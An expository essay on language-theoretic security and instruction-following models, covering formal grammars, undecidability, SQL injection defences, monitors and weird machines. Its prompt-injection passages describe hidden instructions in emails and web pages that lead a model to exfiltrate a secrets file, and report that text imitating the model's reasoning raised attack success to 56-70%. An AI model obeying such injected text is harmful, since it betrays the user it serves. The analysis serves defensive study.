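# Instruction-Following Models as an Attack Surface: The View from Language-Theoretic Security

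## Formal languages, parsers and instruction-following models

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is an approach to software security that treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language and requires a parser exactly strong enough to recognise that language. Its proponents hold that attackers can exploit software because programs accept input languages too powerful for anyone to check. An instruction-following model, a language model that carries out tasks described in ordinary language, accepts any text and may act on it. Such models appear to be the worst case for the theory, but whether they are depends on what "recognise" and "too powerful" mean. Both ideas come from formal language theory, which the linguist Noam Chomsky put into its modern form in the 1950s.

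### Languages, grammars and recognisers

In formal language theory, an alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings. These definitions don't involve meaning. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, point out that a grammar can accept "cat" and reject "katze" without encoding that either word refers to an animal.

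A finite language can be defined by listing its strings. Most useful languages are infinite, so defining them requires a grammar, a finite set of rules that generates every string in the language and no others. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2012) give an example with two rules. The starting symbol S may become either the letter a or another S in round brackets. These rules generate a, (a), ((a)) and so on, but never (a.

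A recogniser is a program that decides whether a string belongs to a language. A parser does the same and, if the string belongs, also returns its structure (roughly, which rules produced it and in what order). In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, an early statement of the LangSec position, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) ask that a parser be sound, complete and terminating. A sound parser accepts only strings in the language, a complete one accepts all of them, and a terminating one eventually stops on every string, valid or not. It's easy to get some of these properties without the others. A program that rejects everything, for example, is sound and terminating, but useless because it rejects every valid string too.

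Parsing can take many steps even when the grammar is small. The Wisconsin slides add a third rule to the bracket grammar that lets a round opening bracket pair with a square closing one, then count the steps for a simple parser that tries the rules in order and backs up when one fails. The string (a] takes 7 attempts, ((a]] takes 17 and (((a]]] takes 37. A string with i pairs of brackets takes 5 × 2<sup>i</sup> − 3 attempts, so a 61-character string with 30 pairs would take over five billion. A parser that stores intermediate results needs only about n³ steps for an input of n symbols.

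### The Chomsky hierarchy

Chomsky sorted grammars into four nested classes. Each class corresponds to a type of abstract machine that can recognise exactly the languages its grammars generate, and the machines differ mainly in their memory.

| Class of language | Example | Machine | Memory | Can a machine always answer yes or no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Dates in a fixed format | Finite-state automaton | A fixed number of states | Yes |
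| Context-free | Balanced brackets | Pushdown automaton | States plus a stack | Yes |
| Context-sensitive | Equal numbers of a, b and c, in that order | Linear-bounded automaton | A tape in proportion to the input | Yes |
| Recursively enumerable | Programs that halt | Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Not for every language in the class |

**Regular languages** are the simplest. Klyne (2002), in *Date and Time on the Internet*, specifies a date as four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two more digits. A finite-state automaton moves from state to state as it reads each symbol, and has no memory beyond the state it is in. For this format it needs eleven states, one for each number of characters read so far from zero to ten, plus one for failure. Note that the pattern also admits 2026-02-31. Klyne deals with that in a separate table of the days in each month. (The stricter language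 is still regular, since there are only finitely many dates with four-digit years, but the pattern of digits and hyphens doesn't capture it.)

A finite-state automaton cannot recognize balanced brackets nested to any depth. Suppose one had k states. It could read anywhere from 0 to k opening brackets, which makes k + 1 cases, so two different counts, m and n, must leave it in the same state. It will then give the same result after m closing brackets in both cases, even though the brackets balance only if there were m opening ones. A pushdown automaton can recognize balanced brackets because it has a stack, a memory from which only the most recently added item can be removed. It adds an item for each opening bracket, removes one for each closing bracket, and accepts if the stack never runs out early and is empty at the end. The languages that pushdown automata can recognize are called **context-free**.

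Strings with some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's form a **context-sensitive** language. Informally, a stack is not enough to recognize this language because matching the b's against the a's empties the stack, leaving no record to compare with the c's. A linear-bounded automaton can move back and forth over a tape whose length is proportional to the input's, so it can cross off one a, one b and one c on each pass and accept if all three run out together. According to Sassaman and colleagues, a data format is at least context-sensitive if a value in one part of the input determines the structure of another part. Most network protocols contain a length field that does this.

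The **recursively enumerable** languages are at the top of the hierarchy and are recognised by Turing machines. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, and computer scientists generally accept that it can compute anything computable. The standard example of a language at this level is the set of programs that eventually halt. A Turing machine can recognise a program in this set by running it and outputting yes when it stops, but if the program never stops, the machine never outputs anything.

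Sassaman and colleagues distinguish a recogniser in the mathematical sense, which may run forever on a string outside the language, from a decider, which always halts with a yes or a no. Only a decider is good enough for security, because a sender can in effect disable a program by giving it an input that it never finishes checking.

### The halting problem and undecidability

No method, even one cleverer than running the program, can decide for every program and every input whether the program halts on that input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) present a short proof in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* Suppose some procedure could decide this correctly. We could then build a program q that takes any program p and uses the procedure to check whether p would halt with its own text as input. If p would halt, q goes into an endless loop, and otherwise q halts at once. When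 q is run on its own text, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so the procedure can't exist.

Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu think this credit needs qualifying, because the paper contains neither the halting problem nor the usual proof; Turing's machines were meant to run forever. Turing did prove that a closely related problem is undecidable, namely whether a program will ever print a given symbol, and anyone who could solve either problem could solve the other. Stephen Kleene published the usual proof in 1952, and the phrase "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis.

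A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. People and software tools can still prove whether many particular programs halt. One can also build a checker that accepts only programs it can prove will halt. Such a checker is sound and always terminates, but it rejects some programs that would halt. Much of practical security relies on this kind of trade-off. The undecidability of the halting problem also depends on unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory must either halt or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself, so its halting problem is decidable in principle. However, a million bits of memory have 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible configurations, which is far too many to check one by one.

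Undecidability also appears lower in the hierarchy, for questions harder than membership. A machine can always decide whether a string belongs to a given context-free language, but no procedure can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether they generate the same language. Sassaman and colleagues note that this question is decidable for deterministic context-free grammars, a narrower class in which the parser never has to guess. Equivalence matters wherever two programs have to read the same message in the same way.

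### How a model takes in text

Natural languages sit fairly low in the hierarchy of formal languages. According to *Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity?* (Öttl, Jäger and Kaup, 2015), all of them are, on current knowledge, "mildly context-sensitive", a small step above context-free. The evidence for that step came from Swiss German, whose grammar allows dependencies between words to cross. Recognising mildly context-sensitive languages is decidable, but standard methods take on the order of n⁶ steps for an input of length n, compared with n³ for context-free languages and n for regular ones.

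This result has limited relevance to language models because it concerns which strings of words are grammatical, and an instruction-following model also accepts ungrammatical ones. It accepts misspelt English, computer code, a mixture of three languages, or gibberish. Its input language is every string that fits in its context window, which a finite-state automaton could recognise by accepting everything. A developer would like to recognise the texts that are safe to act on, but no one has a grammar for those.

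Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model processes the resulting sequence. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. This window usually contains text from several people. The developer of an application supplies a system prompt with standing instructions, the user types a message, and the application may add text it has retrieved, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model as receiving all of this as one continuous stream, together with the earlier conversation and its own reasoning.

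Role markers are tags that label each stretch of the stream as system text, user text, the model's own output, or the output of a tool. They also indicate authority. The system prompt is supposed to outrank the user, and a tool's output should inform the model but never command it. Developers write such rankings down. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's document on how its models should behave, puts at its core a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation.

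Role markers are not a parser, because the same network processes them along with all other input, and the model has to learn in training to follow them. In a conventional program, by contrast, code can check that a date field holds a date and pass it on as a date, and if the program is written correctly, no later step will execute it as a command.

Ye and colleagues measured how well that learning works. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With the whole conversation wrapped in user markers, that probability was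 still 85%, and the probability of the same text being user text was only 2%. So in this model, the style of a passage affected how the model represented its role far more than the markers did. The researchers found the same pattern in other models and with other roles.

### Attacks, and how researchers count them

Untrusted text is any text in a model's input written by someone with no authority to instruct the model. In a prompt injection, untrusted text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a document, a web page or a tool.

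Suppose a user asks a model to summarise the morning's email. In one message, a caterer confirms an order and then asks any software summarising the message to finish with a recipe for lemon cake. If the summary ends with the recipe, the injection has worked. This one is harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to request a copy of the user's files.

The example is awkward because the request would have been legitimate coming from the user. The user's version and the email's version could be identical character for character, so no recogniser that is given only the sentence can tell them apart. Filtering for known attack phrases doesn't work well either. According to lecture notes from Loyola Marymount University, an attacker can put the same instruction in endlessly many ways, including in other languages and in encoded text, so there is no bad character or phrase to block. The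 email may also contain requests that the user wants to hear about, such as the caterer asking for a reply by Friday.

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Sources differ on how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. The Loyola notes list jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, while Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if the user's message impersonates a more privileged role. The simplest way to tell a jailbreak from an indirect injection is by the attacker, who is the user in a jailbreak and a third party in an indirect injection, where the user is usually the victim.

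Researchers measure both with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how successes were counted. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues had models summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to send out a file of secrets. They ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the model uploaded the file. Ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time on the other models. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. Since the models and the task were the same, a low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that another will fail. Repeated attempts also increase the risk. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

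Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that a system completes. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and a utility of zero, like the recogniser that rejects everything. A defence that deleted every request from incoming email would stop the lemon cake but also remove the caterer's Friday deadline. An attack success rate reported without utility is therefore little help in judging whether a defence is worth having.

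The dispute over instruction-following models is about three questions. Can anyone secure a system that accepts arbitrary text and may act on it, or does the LangSec argument rule that out? If the remedy is to restrict the input, how much useful work would the restriction prevent? Are more capable models harder to attack because they are better at telling whose instructions to follow, or easier because an attacker can get them to understand and do more?

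## The argument that an input language can be too powerful to secure

Any program that takes input has to decide which inputs to act on. Sassaman and colleagues infer that every such program contains a recogniser, even if its programmers didn't think of it as one. Sometimes the recogniser is a single piece of code that runs before the rest of the program. More often it consists of tests scattered through the program, such as a length check in one function and a range check in another, and the program in effect accepts any input that passes them all.

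Sassaman and colleagues define exploitation as unexpected computation that an input causes. The recogniser is meant to reject messages that would make the receiving program compute something its designer didn't intend. This works only if some algorithm separates valid inputs from invalid ones. For some input languages, deciding validity amounts to solving the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Programmers still write checks, but these test something other than validity. Whoever writes the rest of the code assumes that any input reaching it is valid, so an attacker looks for an input that passes the checks and breaks that assumption. Such an input puts the program in a state that nobody planned for, and the attacker can then use further input to run computations on it. LangSec researchers call this unintended computer a weird machine.

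On this view, some protocols have an endless supply of vulnerabilities because of how their designers specified them, and more careful programming won't fix that. Sassaman and colleagues add that testing can't fix it either, and that an undecidable problem has no "80/20" solution that gets most of the benefit for little effort. They conclude that nobody can secure a system in practice if its valid inputs are hard to parse.

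A program's checks can also fall short of its assumptions where validity is decidable. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, describe a frustration that most programmers know: a function should validate its data before using it, but the information it needs is somewhere else. Suppose a message begins with a field stating that 40 bytes of text follow. The function that copies the text may receive only the number 40, so it cannot tell how many bytes arrived or how much room there is for them. Each programmer can reasonably believe that some other function did the checking. LANGSEC's summary page, *Language-theoretic Security*, describes such recognition code as "scattered throughout the program". The LangSec remedy is a recogniser that matches the language of valid inputs. Ideally, a tool generates it from a grammar, and the rest of the program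 receives only what the recogniser has accepted.

*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011), a shorter statement of the same argument, concedes that a correct parser "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable". The paper splits correctness into whether an input fits the grammar and whether acting on it takes the program from one permitted state to another. For example, a request to empty a bank account can be well formed, but the bank's software must still check who sent it.

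### Two principles

Sassaman and colleagues derive two design principles from this argument. One is the minimal-power principle, which they also phrase as "Starve the Turing beast". Designers should make an input language no more complex than its purpose requires, and parse it with the weakest machine that can do so. If a format doesn't need nested structures, its specification shouldn't allow them. Designers should therefore treat computing power as a privilege, like permission to read a file, and grant as little of it as they can.

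*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* gives some examples. The packets of ATM, a telecommunications protocol, have a fixed length and form a regular language. JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, has to represent objects inside objects, so it needs a context-free language but nothing stronger. The paper criticizes HTML, the language of web pages, for becoming more powerful. Version 4 was not Turing-complete (able to express any computation), but version 5 is when combined with its styling language.

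There are two arguments for the minimal-power principle. One is that people can check a weak language more reliably, and the other is that an attacker who takes over a weak parser gets less computing power. The second is less convincing because parsers run on general-purpose processors. If a date parser has a memory bug, the attacker may get the whole processor, even though dates are a regular language. To address this, Sassaman and colleagues propose reprogrammable chips that turn into a finite-state or pushdown automaton for each parsing task. Without such hardware, the case for the principle rests mostly on ease of checking.

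The equivalence principle requires components that exchange messages to parse them identically. If a receiver decodes a different meaning from the one the sender encoded, an attacker may be able to have one component approve a message that another acts on under a different interpretation. Equivalence is undecidable for context-free grammars in general, so Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to use only deterministic ones.

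Their main example is web certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real website of a bank, for example. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) describes how a site gets one. The site's owner generates a public and a private key, then sends a request to a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, to link the public key to the site's name. The authority looks up who administers the domain, usually emails that person for confirmation, and then signs the certificate. When a browser visits the site, it checks the signature and compares the name in the certificate with the site's name.

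An attacker requests a certificate for a name made up of a bank's address, followed by a null character (a byte with the value zero) and then a domain the attacker owns. The authority's software reads the whole name, takes the last part to be the domain, and sends a confirmation request to its owner, the attacker, who approves it. The browser, however, treats a null character as the end of a string, so it reads only the bank's address and accepts the certificate as the bank's. In Firefox, the same trick worked with a wildcard in place of the bank's address, which gave the attacker a certificate valid for every site on the web.

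Kaminsky and colleagues found other disagreements by comparing how different programs read the same certificate, a method Sassaman and colleagues call parse tree differential analysis. When a certificate contained several names, the widely used library OpenSSL returned the first, Firefox trusted the last, and Internet Explorer trusted them all. Moxie Marlinspike independently discovered the null-character flaw, but the systematic comparison revealed a cluster of related flaws.

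The certificate case is strong evidence that components need to parse identically, but weak evidence that undecidability prevents them from doing so. "Read until the first null" and "read as many bytes as the length field states" are both simple rules, and anyone who compared them would have seen the difference. According to *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, programmers had written certificate parsers by hand because the specification didn't lend itself to generating them, which is a more mundane explanation. The theorem about grammars also concerns whether two grammars generate the same set of strings, whereas the authority and the browser both accepted the attacker's certificate but disagreed about what it said. Two parsers can disagree in this way even if they accept exactly the same strings.

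### Dejector: a defence built on a smaller language

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A login page might build a query by pasting what a visitor types into this template:

`select rights from table where username = '…' and password = '…'`

In an SQL injection, the visitor types text that changes the structure of the query. *Guns and Butter* (Hansen and Patterson, 2005) gives the standard case. The attacker enters the administrator's username (root) and a password that closes the quoted string early, then adds the word "or" and a comparison that is always true. This makes the whole condition true whatever the real password is, so the database grants root's rights. The database's parser accepts the query because it is valid SQL.

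The usual advice at the time was to screen what the visitor typed with regular expressions, which are patterns that a finite-state automaton can match. Hansen and Patterson looked at six textbooks and found that three didn't mention input validation, one mentioned it without discussing it, and two recommended regular expressions. According to one of those two, rejecting 1% of valid data is far more annoying than letting through 10% of invalid data. Hansen and Patterson think this is a false choice that arises from using the wrong tool on the wrong text. The effect of a visitor's text depends on the query around it, so the program should validate the complete query. Regular expressions can't do this because SQL allows expressions nested to any depth, which a finite-state automaton can't match.

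Their own tool, Dejector, relies on a distinction described in the accompanying slides, *Stopping Injection Attacks with Computational Theory* (2005). Legitimate input changes what a query means, while an injection also changes its structure. For example, two ordinary passwords produce queries whose parse trees differ only in the passwords.

To use Dejector, a programmer supplies a set of known-good queries and marks the parts that may vary. Dejector parses these queries with the database's own grammar and discards every rule, and every alternative within a rule, that none of them uses. A toy grammar shows the effect:

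```
Full grammar
  Query      →  select Column from Table where Condition
  Condition  →  Column = Value
              | Condition and Condition
              | Condition or Condition
  Value      →  string | number | ( Query )

Reduced grammar for the login query
  Query      →  select rights from table where First and Second
  First      →  username = string
  Second     →  password = string
```

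Deleting the unused alternatives isn't enough. The login query uses "Condition and Condition" once and "Column = Value" twice, so a grammar that kept both alternatives would allow any number of extra comparisons joined by "and". Sassaman and colleagues note in describing Dejector that one must therefore make separate copies of a rule when different places in the known-good queries use different alternatives. In the toy grammar, First and Second are these copies.

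A parser generator, a standard tool that turns a grammar into a working parser, then produces a recogniser from the reduced grammar. When a visitor submits the login form, the application assembles the complete query and runs the recogniser on it before sending anything to the database. If the visitor enters "root" and "squeamish ossifrage", the query is

`select rights from table where username = 'root' and password = 'squeamish ossifrage'`

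and every part of it matches a rule, so the recogniser accepts it. (The database may still find that the password is wrong, which is a separate matter.) With the attacker's password, the recogniser reads up to the early quotation mark without trouble, and the password at that point is an empty string. The next word is "or". The reduced grammar allows nothing after the second string, so the recogniser rejects the query and the database never sees it.

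Dejector follows the minimal-power principle by shrinking the language. In this example the shrunken language is regular, since it is fixed text with two slots, so by that principle a pushdown automaton is more than the task needs. The greater benefit of using the database's grammar is that Dejector ends each string where the database does. Sassaman and colleagues show how rival tools came to parse queries differently from the database. Some approximated SQL with a finite-state automaton. The developers of one reported that the nested constructions it ignored didn't occur in practice, but Sassaman and colleagues found four in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Other tools used a grammar for a different dialect of SQL. In 2006 PostgreSQL was found to mishandle multibyte character encodings, and a validator that assumed one byte per character could accept a string that the database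 would read as ending early.

Dejector uses PostgreSQL's own grammar, so it works only with particular versions of PostgreSQL. The first release covered versions 8.0.3 to 8.0.5, according to the project's announcement, *libdejector for PostgreSQL 8.0 series goes live!* (2005).

The programmer must also still choose a safe sublanguage. In the mailing-list message *Re: Questions for Meredith* (2007), Patterson warned against marking a whole expression as changeable when only a string should be. An SQL expression can contain other expressions, so an attacker could then insert a condition that is always true, such as a check that the database contains tables. Patterson considered having Dejector raise an error in such cases, or letting programmers delete individual rules such as the one for "or". In a second message a week later, Patterson doubted that five database administrators would agree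 on a default sublanguage, and wanted people to use Dejector as one of several layers of defence. Hansen and Patterson had already warned that whether a sublanguage meets the programmer's security expectations is generally undecidable. They also didn't think their method was practical for Turing-complete input languages.

PostgreSQL's developers discussed Dejector in 2008 in the thread *Re: Protection from SQL injection*. One participant pointed out that it needed a sample for every query, that the project had been inactive since 2005, and that parameterised queries made it unnecessary. In a parameterised query, the application sends the template and the visitor's text separately, so the text can't alter the structure. Josh Berkus replied that parameterised queries don't help applications that replace whole phrases of a query, as search pages often do. Parameterised queries also depend on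 correct software underneath. SonarSource's *Double Dash, Double Trouble* lists flaws in six database client libraries that allowed injection in certain parameterised queries when the library used a simpler protocol, which sends each query as a single piece of text.

### Monitors

Many organisations protect vulnerable software by adding a monitor, such as an intrusion detection system that checks network traffic for attacks. Sassaman and colleagues argue that a monitor can determine whether traffic will harm the target only if it interprets the traffic as the target does. Otherwise, an attacker can send traffic that the monitor interprets as harmless but the target interprets differently. Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed in 1998 that attackers could do this because the monitor and the target reassembled the same packets into different sessions. Adding a monitor therefore replaces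 the problem of recognising valid input with the problem of establishing that two programs compute the same thing, which is also undecidable for complex protocols. The target remains as vulnerable as before, and the monitor may have exploitable bugs of its own.

Monitors that watch a program's behaviour have a similar weakness. A common kind learns which sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) are normal and raises an alarm at unusual ones. Attackers can do what they want using only sequences that look normal. Sassaman and colleagues think that more elaborate models of normal behaviour make matters worse, because it is harder to show that a more complex model matches what it is supposed to detect.

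This is a good argument against a monitor that tries to imitate a complicated program, but it doesn't apply to every component that inspects input. Dejector, a separate checker in front of a database, only has to ensure that every query it lets through belongs to a small, known set. It doesn't have to predict how the database would interpret every possible query. In general, even for deterministic grammars, no algorithm can decide whether one language is contained in another. But Hansen and Patterson prove that containment is guaranteed if the smaller grammar consists of rules taken from the larger one and has the same starting symbol. A checker can also rewrite input. Sassaman and colleagues approve of traffic normalisers, which remove ambiguity from network traffic before it reaches the target, leaving less room for the target to interpret it differently.

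### Postel's rule

Programmers have often defended lenient parsing by citing Jon Postel, an early designer of internet protocols, who advised them to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. The advice helped programs by different authors work together. It also led each program to repair malformed messages in its own way, and the equivalence principle implies this is dangerous.

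Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus think people have misread Postel. The 1980 version of his rule told programs to accept any message they could interpret, for example by not objecting to technical errors "where the meaning is still clear". On a strict reading, a program should reject a message whose meaning is unclear. But a message is clear only if the program can't confuse it with another, and that depends on what other messages the protocol allows. Clarity is thus a property of the whole protocol, and Sassaman and his coauthors expect to find it only in protocols that are easy to parse. A later standard, from 1989, states the rule alongside a warning to assume that the network is full of malevolent senders. Its example of tolerance is a program that carries on after receiving an unknown error code. This is harmless because the code has a fixed length and doesn't affect how the program reads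 the rest of the message, whereas the same tolerance with a length field could make the program misread everything that follows.

Under their "patch" to the rule, programmers should be definite about what they accept, generate the recogniser from a grammar with no more power than the language needs, and treat that power as a privilege. The drawback is that a strict program will reject messages from badly written but non-malicious programs. The paper accepts this drawback but doesn't estimate how large it is.

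### Inputs of limited length

The argument relies heavily on undecidability, but real inputs have a maximum length. Any language with a maximum string length is finite, and every finite language is regular, because a finite-state automaton can have a separate path for each string. So it seems that no real program has an undecidable input language, or even a non-regular one.

However, the automaton may be impractically large. To check whether round brackets are balanced in strings of at most 200 characters, it needs to track only the current depth and the number of characters read, so about 20,000 states are enough. With both round and square brackets, it must remember the order of all the open brackets, which can be up to 100 deep, and this takes more than 10<sup>30</sup> states. No one could build that automaton, but a short program with a 100-item stack recognises the same language easily.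 When input length is limited, a language's level in the Chomsky hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to how hard the language is to check.

Limiting the length of inputs in an undecidable language guarantees that a recognizer exists, but there is no general way to construct it. For example, the programs of at most 1,000 characters that eventually halt form a finite set, so some automaton recognizes them. But a procedure that could construct the right automaton for any length limit would solve the halting problem. To make the problem decidable, one has to limit the computation as well. One can decide whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

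Sassaman and colleagues run into the length problem themselves when they discuss PKCS#1, a standard for digital signatures. A signed block consists of two fixed bytes, a run of filler bytes, a zero byte, a code for the hash function, and the hash, and it must be as long as the signer's key. They claim to prove that this format is not context-free. Their proof uses the pumping lemma, by which any long enough string in a context-free language contains parts that one can repeat without leaving the language. They argue that repeating any part of a PKCS#1 block makes it longer than the fixed length allows. But a language whose strings have a fixed length is finite and therefore regular, and no string in it is long enough for the lemma to apply. If the length may vary, the filler can be any number of identical bytes, and the language is still regular. Even the machine they construct for the format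 works like a finite-state automaton, reading the block once from left to right and writing nothing. In 2006 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to forge signatures against programs that didn't check the filler properly. Those programs had failed at an easy recognition task, so the forgeries are good evidence for generating recognisers from grammars but don't show that the format was too powerful.

The argument also depends on whether "valid" means "fits the grammar" or "safe to act on". *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* states that SQL became Turing-complete when it gained a clause for recursive queries, and that recognising it is therefore undecidable. But PostgreSQL parses such queries with a deterministic context-free grammar, so checking whether they are well formed is straightforward. No algorithm can decide in general what they will do, such as whether they will finish.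 The undecidability argument therefore applies when the receiver runs the input as a program and validity depends on the program's behaviour. Even then, a checker can work by accepting only a subset known to be safe, as Dejector does, though it will reject some harmless inputs.

With these corrections, the claim that some input languages are impossible to secure becomes a claim that checking them takes more work than people manage to do correctly, or that making them checkable means giving up useful inputs. This is still a serious claim, but it is a matter of degree, which theorems about unlimited inputs can't settle.

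### Unambiguous and deterministic grammars

Sassaman and colleagues also write, mistakenly, that all unambiguous context-free grammars are deterministic, and *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* puts the boundary in the same place in its summary of the Chomsky hierarchy. A grammar is unambiguous if every string has at most one parse tree, but a parser reading from left to right may still have to guess. One counterexample is the language of even-length strings of 0s and 1s that read the same backwards. Its obvious grammar is unambiguous because it builds each string outward from the middle in exactly one way. But a pushdown automaton has to switch from storing symbols to comparing them at the middle, and it can't determine where the middle is until it reaches the end.

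The two classes differ in ways that matter for both principles. A parser can process a deterministic language in time proportional to the length of the input, but for some unambiguous grammars the standard table of partial results has on the order of n² entries for every input of length n, according to *Average-Case Parsing of Unambiguous Context-Free Grammars* (2026). Sassaman and colleagues' diagram of the hierarchy puts unambiguous grammars in the region where equivalence is decidable, but *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars* (2023) describes equivalence for these grammars as a recognised open problem. It is equally wrong to say that equivalence is undecidable for everything beyond the deterministic languages, because the known proofs of undecidability all use extremely ambiguous grammars, as Makarov notes in *Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous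 grammars has not been solved back in 1966?* (2022).

Limited length helps here too. Makarov (2022), in *Cocke-Younger-Kasami-Schwartz-Zippel algorithm and relatives*, gives a randomised test of whether two unambiguous grammars generate the same strings up to length n. It takes a number of steps proportional to n³ times the combined size of the grammars, where comparing every string would take exponential time. If the test reports a difference, there is one. It can miss a difference, with a probability of at most one half per run under suitable settings, so 20 independent runs reduce the risk to less than one in a million. (This compares only which strings the grammars generate, so it wouldn't have caught the certificate flaw.)

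Little in the LangSec argument depends on the mistake. The equivalence principle rightly recommends deterministic languages, and the SQL databases that Sassaman and colleagues discuss all use deterministic grammars. But the mistake could mislead protocol designers into thinking that an unambiguous grammar is enough. The later advice of Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, to keep a language regular "or at most context free", is even looser, because it also allows ambiguous grammars, for which equivalence is undecidable. Designers also have no general test for whether a context-free grammar is unambiguous or whether its language is deterministic. Otto lists both problems as unsolvable in the lectures *Automata and Grammars*. Designers can instead write the grammar for a parser generator that handles only a particular deterministic class, and change the grammar until the tool accepts it without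 conflicts.

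## Weird machines and the definition of an exploit

LangSec researchers hold that exploitation is unexpected computation. Applying this view requires stating which computations the program's designer expected. The early LangSec papers mostly left this to intuition. Sergey Bratus of Dartmouth College introduced their central term, "weird machine", as a description of what skilled attackers do, in a talk that the bibliography *What are Weird Machines?* dates to 2009. A precise definition came several years later, and it changes what one can infer from the power of an input language.

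### From buffer overflows to weird machines

Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011), in *Exploit Programming*, trace the idea to changes in how attackers used memory bugs. In the classic buffer overflow, a program copies input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the input's length. The excess overwrites nearby memory, including the address where the program should continue when the current function ends. The attacker's input includes machine code, and the overwritten address now sends the processor to it. Bratus and colleagues point out that the program's own code performed the copying and the jump that made the attack possible, although most readers concentrated on the injected code.

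In 1997 a researcher known as Solar Designer showed that attackers didn't need to inject code, because the standard library loaded with the program already contained code for starting a command shell. By 2000 others were chaining several borrowed pieces of code together, each passing control to the next. A common defence prevents the processor from running input as code, but it doesn't stop this technique. The attacker's input is data that selects and orders pieces of the target's code, much as a program selects and orders a processor's instructions. Bratus and colleagues call these pieces "weird instructions", which together make up the weird machine.

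Even a memory allocator can supply weird instructions. One widely used allocator kept its free blocks in a linked list and stored the links next to the program's data. An attacker who used an overflow to change those links could choose both the value that the allocator later wrote during routine bookkeeping and the address it wrote to.

Bratus and colleagues regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation its owners thought impossible. Their example is the Good Times hoax, a warning that reading a certain email would harm your computer. Experts rightly laughed at it because email was plain text. A few years later, email programs began to support active content, which made it possible for reading an email to cause harm.

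Bratus and colleagues write that bugs greatly increase the number of states a program can be in, and that the weird machine consists of the extra states and the transitions that inputs can trigger between them. They don't give a test for which states are extra. Dullien (2017) sets out to supply one in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, remarking that the LangSec literature often leaves the term "weird machine" "informally and vaguely defined" and varies its meaning slightly.

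### Intended machines and weird states

Dullien starts with the program the developer meant to write. Since real computers have finite memory, one can describe this program as an **intended finite-state machine**, usually with a huge number of states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another and may produce an output. The actual program is an emulator that makes a general-purpose computer behave like the intended machine.

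Dullien's example is a small server that stores secrets. Each request consists of two 32-bit numbers, a password and a secret. If no stored pair has that password, the server stores the new pair. Otherwise, it outputs the secret stored with that password and deletes the stored pair. The server has room for 5,000 pairs, and it outputs zero as an error message if it has no room or if either number is zero. The intended machine has one state for every possible set of stored pairs, or roughly 10<sup>80,000</sup> states.

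Dullien compares the computer with the intended machine using a partial function that maps the computer's states to the intended states they represent. This sorts the computer's states into three kinds.

| State of the computer | Definition | Example in the server |
|---|---|---|
| Sane | The function maps it to an intended state | Memory holds three pairs with different passwords |
| Transitory | It occurs partway through an intended transition, which the program will complete before any output, whatever further input arrives | The program has written a new password but not yet its secret |
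| Weird | It is neither sane nor transitory | Two stored pairs have the same password |

A program can enter a weird state because of a programmer's mistake, a hardware fault or corruption of the stored program. Its code then continues to apply the transitions that the developer wrote for sane states, and these turn one weird state into another. Dullien defines the **weird machine** as the computing device that results when the program's emulated transitions operate on weird states. This machine runs until the computer returns to a sane or transitory state.

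All this assumes an intended machine. Developers of ordinary programs seldom specify it fully, and a language model may not have one.

### Input as a program

A programmer usually thinks of the code as the program and the input as data. Dullien argues that whoever sends the input can just as reasonably think of the input as the program. Someone sending requests to a server can't change its code, but can choose any sequence of requests, and each request changes the server's memory in a predictable way. In this view, each request is an instruction, the server's code determines what the instruction does, and the memory's contents are the data. There is no mathematical difference between the two views.

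While the server works correctly, this change of view has no practical consequences, because requests can only reach states the developer intended. It starts to matter when the server enters a weird state, because the attacker then has a programmable machine whose instructions nobody designed. These instructions are often awkward to use, and the attacker has to discover what they do. Nobody knows in advance how many states the attacker can reach, so it is difficult to show that no harmful program exists.

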